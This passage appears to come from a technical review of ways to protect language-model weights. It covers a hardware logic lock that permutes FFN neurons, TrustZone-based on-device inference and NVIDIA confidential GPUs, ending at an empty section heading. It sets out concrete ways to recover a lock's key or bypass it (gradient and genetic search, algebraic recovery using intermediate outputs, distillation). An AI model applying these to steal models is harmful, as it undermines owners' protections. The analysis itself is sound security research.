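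The released weights may also contain some information about the key, because W̃_down contains Kᵀ. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the random signs in Rᵀ help to hide the key. They do not say whether the signs are secret. The accelerator has to apply R at run time, so an attacker with all the model's parameters would presumably have the signs too.

The risk is greatest when the locked model is a slightly altered version of a public one. Kᵀ only reorders the first n rows of Rᵀ Pᵀ W_down. An attacker could find P by comparing the locked and public up-projections, calculate the expected rows from the public down-projection, and match them with the locked rows to recover the order. This attack would need R but no oracle. LLA therefore suits models whose original weights have never been public.

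### A four-lane example

A small example shows why LLA uses the random signs. Suppose an FFN has four protected neurons, whose values after the non-linear function are (8, 1, 0, 0). The first value is the outlier. Each position is a lane, and the scaled Hadamard matrix is

½ × [ 1 1 1 1 ; 1 −1 1 −1 ; 1 1 −1 −1 ; 1 −1 −1 1 ]

Multiplying the four values by this matrix gives (4.5, 3.5, 4.5, 3.5). Suppose the random signs are (1, −1, 1, 1). The rotated values are then

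(4.5, −3.5, 4.5, 3.5)

No lane now stands out. Suppose the secret key swaps the first two lanes. The released down-projection reverses this swap and then the rotation. On a licensed chip, the two swaps and the rotation cancel out, so the original down-projection weights receive the correct input, (8, 1, 0, 0).

A chip without the key does not make the first swap. The swap in the released weights still takes place and changes the values to (−3.5, 4.5, 4.5, 3.5). Reversing the signs gives (−3.5, −4.5, 4.5, 3.5), and applying the Hadamard matrix again gives

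(0, 1, −8, 0)

The large value has moved from the first lane to the third and become negative. It now passes through the third neuron's weights, which affect other features or the same ones differently. The first neuron, which should have produced the outlier, contributes nothing.

Without the random signs, the rotated values would be (4.5, 3.5, 4.5, 3.5), and the unwanted swap would change them to (3.5, 4.5, 4.5, 3.5). Reversing the rotation would then give

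(8, 0, 0, −1)

The outlier is intact in the first lane, and only the unimportant value of 1 is misplaced. This is because the first row of the Hadamard matrix is all 1s, so it spreads the 8 into four equal parts of 4, and reordering equal numbers has no effect. The random signs turn these parts into (4, −4, 4, 4), so their order matters.

Some swaps remain harmless to the outlier even with the signs. Exchanging the first and fourth lanes, for example, gives (8, 0, −1, 0), because the outlier's parts in those lanes have the same sign. Such luck is very unlikely with thousands of lanes. The share of an outlier that returns to its proper lane is

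(number of lanes with matching signs − number with opposite signs) / n

where the comparison is between the outlier's sign pattern before and after the unwanted reordering. In the failed example above, two lanes matched and two did not, so the share was zero. For a random wrong key and groups of 16, the expected share is about 1/16, since on average one lane in each group stays in place.

The same calculation shows that a partly correct key restores part of the outlier. If an attacker places half of a large number of lanes correctly and the rest at random, roughly half of the outlier's value returns. This fits the aim of giving each lane a similar influence on the model. LLA therefore differs from a cipher, in which a key with one wrong bit should be useless.

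### The locking module on the chip

AI accelerators commonly multiply matrices with a systolic array, a grid of small processing elements that pass numbers to their neighbours on each clock cycle. Each element multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. LLA attaches its locking module to the array's output, where results emerge in parallel lanes.

The timing of those results depends on the array's dataflow, meaning which numbers stay in place and which move. In a weight-stationary array, each element holds one weight. In *SPMW* (2026), which describes a way to program such arrays, inputs move horizontally and partial sums move vertically. Each element multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to the sum from above, and sends the new sum on. In an output-stationary array, each element keeps its own sum while inputs and weights move past it. *DiP* (2024)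 notes that Google's TPU uses a weight-stationary array, and that moving both inputs and weights doubles the memory bandwidth the array needs.

A weight-stationary array finishes its columns one tick apart, because inputs reach each column one tick after the previous one. *SystolicAttention* (2025) explains that an array with N columns needs delays of 0 to N − 1 ticks to line up its results. LLA must line up the results before it can reorder a group, so with 16 lanes the first result waits 15 ticks for the last. An output-stationary array may need different delays, so LLA's trigger logic sets them according to the dataflow.

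The trigger logic also controls when the key is applied. During ordinary matrix multiplications, it lets every lane pass straight through. When the array reaches the step that involves K, the logic delays the lanes so that they arrive together and loads the key bits into the switches. Li and colleagues describe this step as the array computing the K matrix. Most likely, the array multiplies by R and the module reorders the results as they leave.

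The arrays are much smaller than the matrices in a language model, so a chip divides each multiplication into tiles. A weight-stationary array may produce several intermediate results that the chip then adds together. LLA applies the same key to each of them. This gives the right answer because reordering two rows of numbers in the same way and then adding them is the same as adding them first:

(A + B)K = AK + BK

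Li and colleagues say that this arrangement needs no particular compiler (the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip) and needs only small changes to the accelerator.

### The Beneš network and the key length

The reordering takes place in a Beneš network, a design from 1960s research on telephone switching. It consists of stages of small switches, each with two inputs and two outputs. Each switch passes its inputs straight through or swaps them, depending on a key bit. With enough stages, the network can put its inputs in any order.

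A four-lane network has three stages with two switches each:

1. In the first stage, one switch takes lanes 1 and 2, and the other takes lanes 3 and 4. Each sends its upper output to the upper switch in the middle stage and its lower output to the lower one.
2. The two middle switches pass on or swap what they receive. Each sends its upper output to the upper switch in the last stage and its lower output to the lower one.
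3. The two last switches pass on or swap their inputs, and their four outputs are the reordered lanes.

If all six key bits are 0, the lanes come out in their original order. Setting only the bit for the first switch to 1 swaps lanes 1 and 2. Setting only the bit for the upper switch in the last stage has the same effect, so different keys can produce the same order.

In general, a network with m lanes, where m is a power of two, has 2 log₂ m − 1 stages of m/2 switches. The number of key bits is therefore

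(m/2)(2 log₂ m − 1) = m log₂ m − m/2

Dividing by m gives log₂ m − ½ key bits per protected neuron. With the default of 16 lanes, a network has 7 stages of 8 switches, for a total of 56 key bits, or 3.5 per neuron. Protecting 2,048 neurons takes 128 such groups and 7,168 bits. The table shows the effect of other group sizes.

| Lanes per group | Stages | Switches per stage | Key bits per group | Key bits per neuron | Key bits for 2,048 neurons |
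|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 3,072 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 2.5 | 5,120 |
| 16 | 7 | 8 | 56 | 3.5 | 7,168 |
| 32 | 9 | 16 | 144 | 4.5 | 9,216 |

The key length overstates the number of different locks because different keys can produce the same lane order. A 16-lane network has 2⁵⁶ switch settings but only about 2.1 × 10¹³ (roughly 2⁴⁴) possible orders. For 128 groups, the attacker faces about 2⁵⁶⁶⁴ combinations instead of 2⁷¹⁶⁸, though both are far too many to search. The practical danger comes from attacks that improve a key step by step. Partial recovery of outliers may make these attacks easier.

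Li and colleagues report that a 7,168-bit key adds less than 0.1% to the model's computation. A rough calculation supports this. Multiplying 2,048 values by a full 2,048 × 2,048 matrix requires about 4.2 million multiplications per token. A model with eight billion weights performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so the rotation adds about 0.05%. This overhead grows with the square of the number of protected neurons and would reach about 0.8% for 8,192 neurons. Ashkboos and colleagues describe a faster method for Hadamard matrices that needs about n log₂ n operations, or 22,500 for 2,048 neurons. However, a systolic array built for ordinary matrix multiplication may not be able to use it.

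## How well LLA withstood its tests

Li and colleagues tested LLA on four language models from the Minitron family, which NVIDIA made by shrinking larger models. They measured how much damage wrong keys did, then attacked the locked models to try to recover the right key. They ran all the experiments on a workstation with one NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU.

| Model | FFN type | D_m | D_ff | MMLU | Perplexity |
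|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron 4B | standard | 3,072 | 9,216 | 0.546 | 5.44 |
| Minitron 8B | standard | 4,096 | 16,384 | 0.609 | 3.14 |
| Llama-3.1 Minitron 4B W | gated | 3,072 | 9,216 | 0.582 | 4.32 |
| Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B | gated | 4,096 | 11,520 | 0.652 | 1.73 |

The last two columns give the scores of the unlocked models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 0.25. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The paper does not name the text used to measure perplexity, so these values are only useful for comparisons within the paper.

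### What wrong keys did

Li and colleagues protected between 256 and 8,192 neurons, which is 3% to 89% of the neurons in Minitron 4B's locked FFN. For each setting, they averaged the results from 10 random keys. LLA made the models unusable in every setting, while HPNN's sign changes did only slight damage in most of them.

LLA was compared with only one rival method, HPNN, which was designed for classifiers trained under a key. *TransLinkGuard* (2024), which protects transformers on users' devices, would have been a closer match. LLA was also tested only on text, although the paper presents it as a method for generative models in general. Shi and colleagues describe three locks for image generators (ModelLock, FMLock and PCDiff), and it is unknown how LLA would compare with them.

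An ablation study removed or replaced one part of LLA at a time to show which parts cause the damage. It tested each version on Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B with 100 random keys. Locking a different block, or different neurons in the same block, caused very little damage. Without the rotation, some wrong keys left the model working fairly well because they happened to leave most of the critical neurons in place. Replacing only the secret reordering with secret sign changes still caused severe damage with every key.

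The damage therefore comes mainly from locking the neurons behind the outliers. Reordering still matters because sign changes are easier for an attacker to work out.

### Two attacks on the key

In both attacks, the attacker adjusts a guess at the key until the locked model behaves like the oracle. The measure of similarity is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). For a given prompt, let P be the oracle's probabilities for the next token, Q the locked model's probabilities, and M their average. Then

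JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is 0 if the two models agree exactly and 1 if they never give any probability to the same token. If there were only two tokens, and the oracle gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the locked model gave 0.1 and 0.9, the JSD would be about 0.53.

The genetic attack starts with a collection of random keys. It repeatedly draws a few, keeps those with the lowest JSD, and combines them by taking some groups of neurons from one key and some from another. It also randomly swaps two neurons within a group.

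The gradient attack treats the secret reordering as something to train. An order is a matrix of 0s and 1s, which training cannot adjust gradually, so the attack works with fractions:

1. It replaces the 0s and 1s in the key's permutation matrix G with adjustable numbers.
2. It applies the softmax function to each column, which turns the numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Each lane now receives a blend of several values instead of a single one.
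3. It runs the locked model with these blends, compares the output with the oracle's, and changes the numbers to reduce the JSD.
4. At the end, it sets the largest fraction in each column to 1 and the others to 0.

An attacker with no oracle can run the same attack using ordinary text. The training then adjusts the numbers so that the model predicts the text better.

The gradient attack consistently did better than the genetic one, and attacks with an oracle did better than those without. Larger groups of neurons made the key harder to recover but also longer. When Li and colleagues used sign changes instead of reordering, the gradient attack recovered the whole key of Llama-3.1 Minitron 4B W in several settings. This may be because the attack has to find only one number for each neuron with sign changes, compared with 16 when neurons are reordered in groups of 16.

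The gradient attack can produce invalid keys because it makes each column add up to 1 but not each row, so two lanes can end up with the same value. Sinkhorn normalisation, a standard technique, avoids this by rescaling rows and columns in turn, but the paper does not mention trying it.

### How much of the key the attacks recovered

Li and colleagues measure an attack's success by fidelity, the share of protected neurons it returns to their original positions. They report the best of three attempts for each setting. A random guess scores about 6% with groups of 16. Fidelity never exceeded 86% with 256 protected neurons or 38% with 8,192. The researchers take this to suggest that an attacker cannot restore the original model.

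But fidelity is a poor predictor of how well a partly unlocked model works. In their 2024 attack on HPNN, Li and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of correct key bits. They first tried training alone. With 128-bit keys, this recovered slightly more of the key for the small MLP than for LeNet, yet the MLP's accuracy was only 58.5%, compared with 88.6% for LeNet.

LLA's rotation makes the link weaker still, because it splits an outlier into parts that differ only in sign. A key that puts a part with the right sign in every position restores the outlier at full strength, even if most lanes are in the wrong place. Among all the orders of a 16-lane group that do this, the average fidelity is only about 12%, or about 25% with two important neurons. Mao and colleagues traced the outliers in several other models to only one or two neurons, so an attacker could recover the outliers completely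 at a fidelity of 38%. The other protected neurons would still be scrambled, and how much that matters would depend on the model.

MMLU scores and perplexity after an attack are better evidence. Li and colleagues report that both varied from model to model, but that the locks consistently resisted attacks better with longer keys.

The strongest protection and the smallest increase in computation also come from different settings. The increase of less than 0.1% is for 2,048 protected neurons. The 38% result is for 8,192 neurons, which need a 28,672-bit key and would add closer to 1%.

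### What a better-equipped attacker could try

Each attack had a time limit of two hours (7,200 seconds), which is very little for a thief. A leading model can cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so an attacker could reasonably spend months of work and many GPUs on finding a key instead.

In 2024, Li and colleagues attacked a much easier target, a vision transformer with at most 196 key bits. Training alone took 6,831 to 8,250 seconds, or about two hours, on the same type of GPU. Each training step takes longer on the Minitron models because they are far larger. The LLA paper does not report whether the attacks were still improving when they stopped. Fidelity fell as the number of protected neurons rose, but every attack was limited to two hours, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall is due to the lock and how much to the time limit.

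The earlier attack also had a second stage, which checked and corrected the learned bits. Training alone did little better than guessing on ResNet and the vision transformer. Li and colleagues do not report a similar stage in their tests of LLA.

An attacker could easily try to improve on the 86% result by swapping neurons. The 256 protected neurons form 16 groups, each with 120 possible swaps of two neurons. The attacker could test all 1,920 swaps against the oracle, keep the most helpful ones, and repeat. The genetic attack also used swaps, but it started from random keys. A search from the 86% result might still get stuck, because the rotation makes each swap's effect depend on the others.

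Li and colleagues expect LLA to be more effective on larger models, since these tend to have more outliers and so take more resources to attack. They did not test a model with more than about eight billion weights. The number of possible keys depends on the number of protected neurons and the size of the groups, so a larger model does not necessarily have a longer key, but each guess takes more computation to test.

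### Retraining or replacing the locked block

Instead of finding the key, an attacker could keep a wrong one in place and train the model until it works again. Li and colleagues argue that this can cost more than training a model from scratch, but they report no experiment testing this claim.

The argument is hard to accept for LLA, because nearly all of the released model is intact. The locked FFN has 57 million to 142 million weights in the four test models, or about 1.4 to 2.1% of the total. An attacker could train only these weights. They could also start this training from a partly recovered key, a combination the experiments did not cover.

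*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to test such combinations. It studied defences meant to stop rivals from training a model on another model's outputs. Some seemed effective right after that training but failed once the attacker added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. LLA works differently from those defences, but a lock could also seem stronger than it is if testing stops too early.

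Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power might replace the whole locked block by distillation, training a new block in its place until the model's answers matched the oracle's. Nobody has measured how much computation this would take for LLA, but work on related problems gives some idea.

*Latent Flow Transformer* (2025) replaced a quarter or half of the weights in a 410-million-parameter model with a single new layer, using 2.6 billion tokens of text, far fewer than the trillions now used to train large models. However, the researchers could see the correct numbers going into and out of the part being replaced. LLA's attacker can calculate what goes into the locked block but sees only the oracle's final scores, so training a replacement would probably be harder.

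The position of the locked block may help the defender. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, studied models with some layers hidden in secure hardware. Attackers could build a working replacement by distillation when the top layer was hidden, but hiding the same number of layers near the bottom gave better protection. LLA locks the first or second block, which is also near the bottom, but hides much less of it. The attacker has every weight in the block and lacks only the order of some neurons.

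Hiding more of a model makes it harder to repair. In *Taylor Unswift*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) concealed 1.05 billion weights across all 32 layers of Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning to rebuild them gave an average accuracy of 7.8% on four tests, compared with 46.1% for the original model. Their method also deliberately makes the released model several times slower. The result is weak evidence for LLA because LLA changes only a single block.

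Li and colleagues also state that LLA is less effective on very small generative models, which lack prominent outliers. This matters for licences on phones and other devices, where small models are most useful.

### Geometric attacks and probing

Li and colleagues also argue that LLA resists the geometric attack they used against HPNN, though they did not run it on LLA. The attack's algebraic part has to isolate one neuron at a time, which may be impossible when a layer has more neurons than inputs, as the locked FFN does. The rotation also links the key bits, which makes it difficult to solve for them one at a time.

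These are good reasons to expect that part of the attack to fail. But three of the four networks in the 2024 study also had layers of this kind, and Li and colleagues recovered those networks' keys by combining training with checks and corrections. LLA has all its key bits in one block, so an attacker can check any complete key by comparing the model's outputs with the oracle's.

The paper argues that LLA resists probing and side-channel attacks because only delay registers lie between the systolic array and the locking module, and because the chip follows the same sequence of steps whatever the key. The fixed sequence should prevent the key from affecting the timing, but power use could still leak information, since it can depend on the order in which values pass along the wires. The paper reports no measurements of timing or power use.

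### What the licensed chip has to prevent

All of LLA's results assume that attackers see only the model's final output and cannot run their own models on a licensed chip. If they could see the output of the locked block itself, they would not need to train anything.

An attacker can calculate every value that enters the locking module, because the weights before it are public. The module turns the protected values, U, into UG, and the chip multiplies UG by the first n rows of the released down-projection, where n is the number of protected neurons. When n is 2,048, there are fewer of these rows than numbers in the output (3,072 or 4,096), so the multiplication can normally be reversed. The attacker subtracts the contribution of the unprotected neurons, reverses the multiplication to get UG, and compares it with U. UG contains the same numbers as U in a different order. That order is the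 key, and one token could be enough to find it.

The attacker might see the locked block's output by running a shortened copy of the model that stops after that block. The chip must therefore refuse altered models, for example by checking the owner's digital signature on the weights and instructions. It must also encrypt intermediate results or keep them out of memory that the attacker can read. Li and colleagues do not describe such a signature check or account for its overhead. Customers who want to fine-tune a licensed model on their own data would also need the owner to approve every new version.

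The same check would have to provide much of the protection against corruption. LLA changes only one block, so the lock itself would not reveal a backdoor added to another block's weights. The paper lists corruption and information leakage among the threats it addresses, but its experiments measure only whether an attacker can restore a stolen model.

The hardware overhead figures are estimates too. Li and colleagues count arithmetic operations and key bits, but they did not build a chip and give no measurements of chip area, power or delay. The operation count leaves out the switches, delay registers and key storage, as well as the time needed to change keys as different groups of neurons pass through the array. These may all be small, since sixteen lanes need only 56 switches and 7,168 key bits take up 896 bytes. But the claim of minimal hardware overhead still needs support from a circuit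 design with measured results.

### The lack of independent tests

LLA appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026. Nobody seems to have published an attack on it, a replication or a direct successor since then, so the evidence for its security comes entirely from its designers, who have experience of breaking locks.

*Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* (2026) examined SCONE, a lock for ordinary circuits, and developed an attack on one version of it that works directly from the design of the locked circuit and needs no oracle. A similar study of LLA would look for traces of the key in the released weights, which contain the reverse of the secret order. LLA's designers tried attacks without an oracle, but those relied on training with text and did not analyse the weights themselves.

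## Running the whole model inside protected hardware

LLA needs a new kind of accelerator, whereas many phones and servers already have a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE runs the model without altering its weights and relies on the processor to stop everyone else on the machine from reading them. If that isolation fails, the attacker gets a complete working model, because the weights work without a key.

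### How a TEE isolates code and memory

A TEE stops the operating system and the hypervisor from reading part of the machine's memory. The processor checks each access to that part and lets only code inside the TEE read or change the contents.

Many server processors also encrypt the protected memory, so someone who attaches equipment to the memory chips sees only ciphertext. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, describes how this works in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that contains an entire virtual machine. Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key, which a circuit in the CPU's memory controller uses to encrypt data on the way to memory and decrypt it on the way back.

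Disks, network cards and accelerators normally read and write memory without going through the CPU. A TEE has to block this access too, since whoever controls the machine could use a device to copy the weights. But a language model needs an accelerator to run at a reasonable speed, so the TEE has to allow the accelerator to access protected memory while still blocking other devices.

Small models can run without an accelerator. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on Intel CPUs in two kinds of TEE. SGX, which protects a single program, reduced throughput (tokens per second) by 4.80 to 6.15%. TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, reduced it by 5.51 to 10.68%. TDX is easier to use because ordinary Linux software runs in it unchanged, but the user has to trust a whole operating system. With few simultaneous requests, tokens from a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much as tokens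 from a CPU. At 128 simultaneous requests, the GPU's cost per token matched the CPU's. Intel supported the study and supplied hardware.

### Why a language model strains a phone's TEE

*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) runs language models inside TrustZone, Arm's TEE for phones and other small devices. TrustZone divides a device into a normal world, which runs Linux or another full operating system, and a secure world with its own small operating system. The hardware blocks the normal world from reading secure memory. The assumed attacker is a user or malicious app that has taken over the normal world's operating system.

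Programs in the secure world are usually small, but Llama-3-8B needs about 8 GB for its weights, even at eight bits each, and phones have at most 24 GB of memory. Reserving 8 GB permanently would leave too little for other apps, so the secure world has to take the memory when the model starts and release it afterwards.

Borrowing memory is slow because TrustZone can protect only eight regions, each of which must be contiguous. Linux scatters programs' data across memory, so it first has to move that data out of the way, which took up to 4.2 seconds for 8 GB. The device then has to read the encrypted weights from flash storage, decrypt them (0.9 seconds) and start the model's software (2.3 seconds). Altogether, this added 11.6 seconds before the model began work on the prompt.

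Another difficulty is that the phone's neural processing unit (NPU), which accelerates neural networks, usually belongs to the normal world, where apps use it for tasks such as recognising objects in photos. Without the NPU, the CPU took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt.

### Loading and decrypting the weights in TZ-LLM

TZ-LLM hides much of the loading time by starting the calculation before all the weights have arrived. This is possible because a transformer uses its layers in a fixed order, so the software knows which weights it will need next. Each part of the model goes through four steps:

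1. The secure operating system asks Linux for a block of memory next to the region it already protects, and checks that the block is in the right place.
2. Linux copies the encrypted weights from flash storage into the block. The normal world can still read the block at this stage, but it sees only ciphertext.
3. The secure operating system extends its protection over the block. The weights are now out of Linux's reach, and the model's software decrypts them and verifies a checksum.
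4. The calculation that uses these weights runs while later parts of the model go through the first three steps.

When several tasks are waiting for the CPU, TZ-LLM runs the model's calculations first, then whichever loading task the model needs soonest. It splits the loading tasks into small pieces so that it can interrupt them.

After the model answers, TZ-LLM wipes the weights and returns their memory, working backward from the last layer, so the remaining weights stay in one continuous region. If other apps do not need the memory, the first layers can stay there so that the next answer starts sooner.

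The method suits mixture-of-experts models less well. These models use only some of their weights for each token, but TZ-LLM loads all of them because it cannot predict which ones a token will need.

### Sharing the NPU between two worlds

The simplest way to share the NPU would be to put a copy of its driver in each world, but a flaw anywhere in the Linux driver or the code it depends on, more than 60,000 lines in total, could then expose the secure world. Restarting a driver at each switch would also take 32 milliseconds.

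Wang and colleagues split the driver instead. The control part stays in Linux, where it schedules jobs and manages power. The data part, about 1,000 lines, runs in the secure world and handles the jobs that touch the weights. A secure job runs as follows:

1. The secure driver prepares the job in secure memory and puts an empty "shadow" job in the Linux driver's queue.
2. When the shadow job reaches the front of the queue, the Linux driver hands over the NPU.
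3. The secure driver cuts off Linux's access to the NPU's controls and waits for any earlier job to finish. Only then does it let the NPU read secure memory.
4. The secure driver checks that the real job is the next one due and has not already run, and then starts it.
5. When the job ends, the secure driver withdraws the NPU's access to secure memory and returns the NPU to Linux.

The order in the third step matters because if the NPU gained access to secure memory while a job from the normal world was still running, that job could copy the weights out.

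Linux can still delay secure jobs or refuse to run them. That would stop the model from answering but would not reveal its weights.

### TZ-LLM's measured speed

Wang and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small development board with a Rockchip processor and 16 GB of memory. They compared TZ-LLM with a simple TEE version that loads everything first and uses only the CPU, and with two unprotected versions. The first column of results gives the time to the first token of the answer, averaged over three sets of realistic prompts.

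| Compared with | Time to first token | Speed of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| simple TEE version | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| unprotected, weights loaded from flash | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| unprotected, weights already in memory | 8.1–21.2% longer on two prompt sets, 2.5–3.7 times on the third | 1.3–4.9% slower |

The large gain over the simple TEE version comes mostly from the NPU, which by itself cut the time to the first token by up to 87.2%. The comparison with unprotected loading from flash better shows how much the protection slows the model. This overhead was highest for medium-length prompts, reaching 55.3% in one test with 128 tokens. With short prompts, decryption can run in the background during the slow read from flash, and with long prompts it can run during the NPU's calculations.

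The third set of prompts in the last row consists of short chat messages, which require little calculation, so little of the loading can happen at the same time. Keeping some layers in memory reduces the resulting delay. Other apps slow down by up to 6.7% on a standard benchmark while the phone moves their data, but only until the first token appears.

### What TZ-LLM leaves out

Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory from their threat model, because TrustZone does not encrypt memory. This is a serious gap on a phone, because the owner could use a cold-boot attack to recover any decrypted weights still in memory. They expect future Arm hardware with memory encryption to close the gap.

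They also exclude side channels. Linux can track how much memory each part of the model needs and how long each NPU job takes, which may reveal the model's structure but not its weights.

TZ-LLM is a research prototype built on OpenHarmony, an open-source mobile operating system. It changes both the secure operating system and the Linux kernel, so an app developer could not add it to phones already on sale without the manufacturer's help. The changes are small, at about 110 lines in the secure operating system and 364 in the kernel. Wang and colleagues tested only Rockchip's NPU, but they examined Qualcomm's driver and concluded they could split it the same way.

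The model's owner has to trust the processor, the NPU, the secure operating system, the secure NPU driver and the software that runs the model. Linux, its apps and the other programs in the secure world can all be hostile.

### What a confidential GPU encrypts and what it only isolates

In data centres, NVIDIA's confidential computing extends a CPU's TEE to the GPU. It began with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and continues in Blackwell and Rubin. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the server also needs an Intel CPU with TDX or an AMD CPU with SEV, the equivalent feature. The model's software runs in a confidential virtual machine on the CPU and sends work to the GPU.

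The GPU keeps the decrypted weights in a protected part of its own memory, and hardware firewalls block the CPU and other GPUs from reading it. This isolation stops software attacks, but only encryption protects against someone who can read the memory chips directly. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package to do this, which is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

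| GPU | Link to the CPU | Links between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | encrypted | not encrypted | isolated only |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | encrypted | encrypted | isolated, probably not encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | encrypted | no NVLink | encrypted |

Sources disagree about whether the B200 and B300 encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Blackwell encrypts its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but they could not yet rent a confidential Blackwell GPU to test. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that both Hopper and Blackwell hold weights in HBM as plaintext, because encryption would slow every access. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, also describe HBM as firewalled rather than encrypted, although they rely on Gu and colleagues' analysis, which tested only the H100. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes mention memory encryption for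 the RTX PRO 6000 but not for the B200. The RTX PRO 6000 has memory chips outside the GPU package, where an attacker could reach the wiring more easily.

Hopper GPUs do not encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so a group of eight is assigned to a single customer and nobody else shares the connection. Blackwell GPUs encrypt it, so a cloud company can divide eight GPUs among several customers.

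NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin, extends confidential computing to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. This protects data in transit, but it does not necessarily mean the GPUs' memory is encrypted.

### How data crosses from the CPU to the GPU

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's protected memory, and the link between them may be under an attacker's control. Data therefore passes through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can use:

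1. When the GPU starts, it agrees on secret keys with its driver in the virtual machine.
2. The driver encrypts the data and places it in the bounce buffer. The hypervisor can read the buffer but sees only ciphertext.
3. The GPU copies the ciphertext over the link, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into its protected memory.

Results return by the same path in reverse. The weights usually cross once, when the model loads, but commands, prompts and generated tokens have to cross repeatedly.

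The newer TDISP and IDE standards let the GPU access the virtual machine's memory directly, while hardware encrypts the link. This removes the bounce buffer, but the CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support the standards.

### How much performance confidential GPUs lose

On its developer site, NVIDIA claims that confidential computing delivers up to 98% of normal inference performance. That is close to the best result in its table for the B300, which covers 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Throughput ranged from 92.5% to 99% of normal and averaged about 96%.

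Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich found a similar loss on an H100. Yin and Wang work for Phala. Asad and Grunseid, who wrote *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), work for Confidential.ai. Both companies are in the confidential computing business, but both studies report large losses with standard software. vLLM and SGLang, which appear in the table, are programs for serving language models.

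| Source | GPU | Model and software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5 397B, SGLang with improvements for confidential mode | 1.0–7.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B, vLLM | 4.4–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6 27B, default vLLM | 13.0% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma 4 26B (mixture of experts), default vLLM | 27.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3 8B, standard SGLang | 34.4–38.9% |
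| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen2.5 72B, patched SGLang | median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (mixture of experts), tuned SGLang | 2.8–3.6% |

NVIDIA's figure is realistic for well-tuned software, but a customer who switches on confidential mode and changes nothing else may lose a third of the throughput. The rows use different models and software versions, so they do not show which GPU performs better. Most of Yin and Wang's figures also come from single runs.

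### Why small batches and frequent transfers cost more

The GPU's calculations run at nearly full speed in confidential mode. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal rate. The losses come from communication between the CPU and the GPU.

Each time the CPU launches a piece of work on the GPU, it sends an encrypted command. Asad and Grunseid found that this adds about 12 microseconds per launch on a single B200. If generating the next token for every request in a batch normally takes time T and requires N launches, and each launch takes an extra time c, the step becomes longer by a factor of

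1 + Nc / T

In one test with eight requests, a step took 4.51 milliseconds normally and 6.79 milliseconds in confidential mode. The extra 2.28 milliseconds corresponds to about 185 launches. A larger batch needs roughly the same number of launches but more calculation per launch. If the normal step took 15 milliseconds, the same extra time would make it only 15% longer.

Software can also record a series of launches as a CUDA graph and submit them with one command. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

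Each transfer also adds a fixed delay, so many small transfers are slower than a few large ones. Yin and Wang traced nearly all of the slowdown in one test to 1,138 small copies to the GPU, which took 1,389 microseconds each on average, compared with 31.7 normally.

Serving software usually saves time by starting the next calculation before the last copy has finished. In confidential mode, the CPU has to wait for each copy, so the GPU may sit idle. Turning off vLLM's feature for overlapping copies with calculations recovered 57% of the lost throughput on a B300. Patches that move the waiting to a separate thread can restore much of the overlap.

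The two studies differ on which overhead is largest. Asad and Grunseid say it is the launches, while Yin and Wang ruled out launches in their tests and found that the copies were the likely cause. They used different GPUs and software, and both may be right about their own systems. In either case, the remedy is to communicate less often.

Larger batches can increase the loss when a model runs on several GPUs, because the GPUs exchange results over the encrypted NVLink and more requests mean more traffic. On eight B200s, the loss rose from about zero with up to eight simultaneous requests to 5.4% with 64. Longer answers reduced the loss, because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt. In training, where the GPUs exchange data constantly, the loss was 10 to 13%.

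Loading a model is the largest transfer. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B onto a confidential B300 with the standard loader, but 8.4 seconds with a loader that opened several encrypted channels at once.

### Who can use confidential GPUs and what they have to trust

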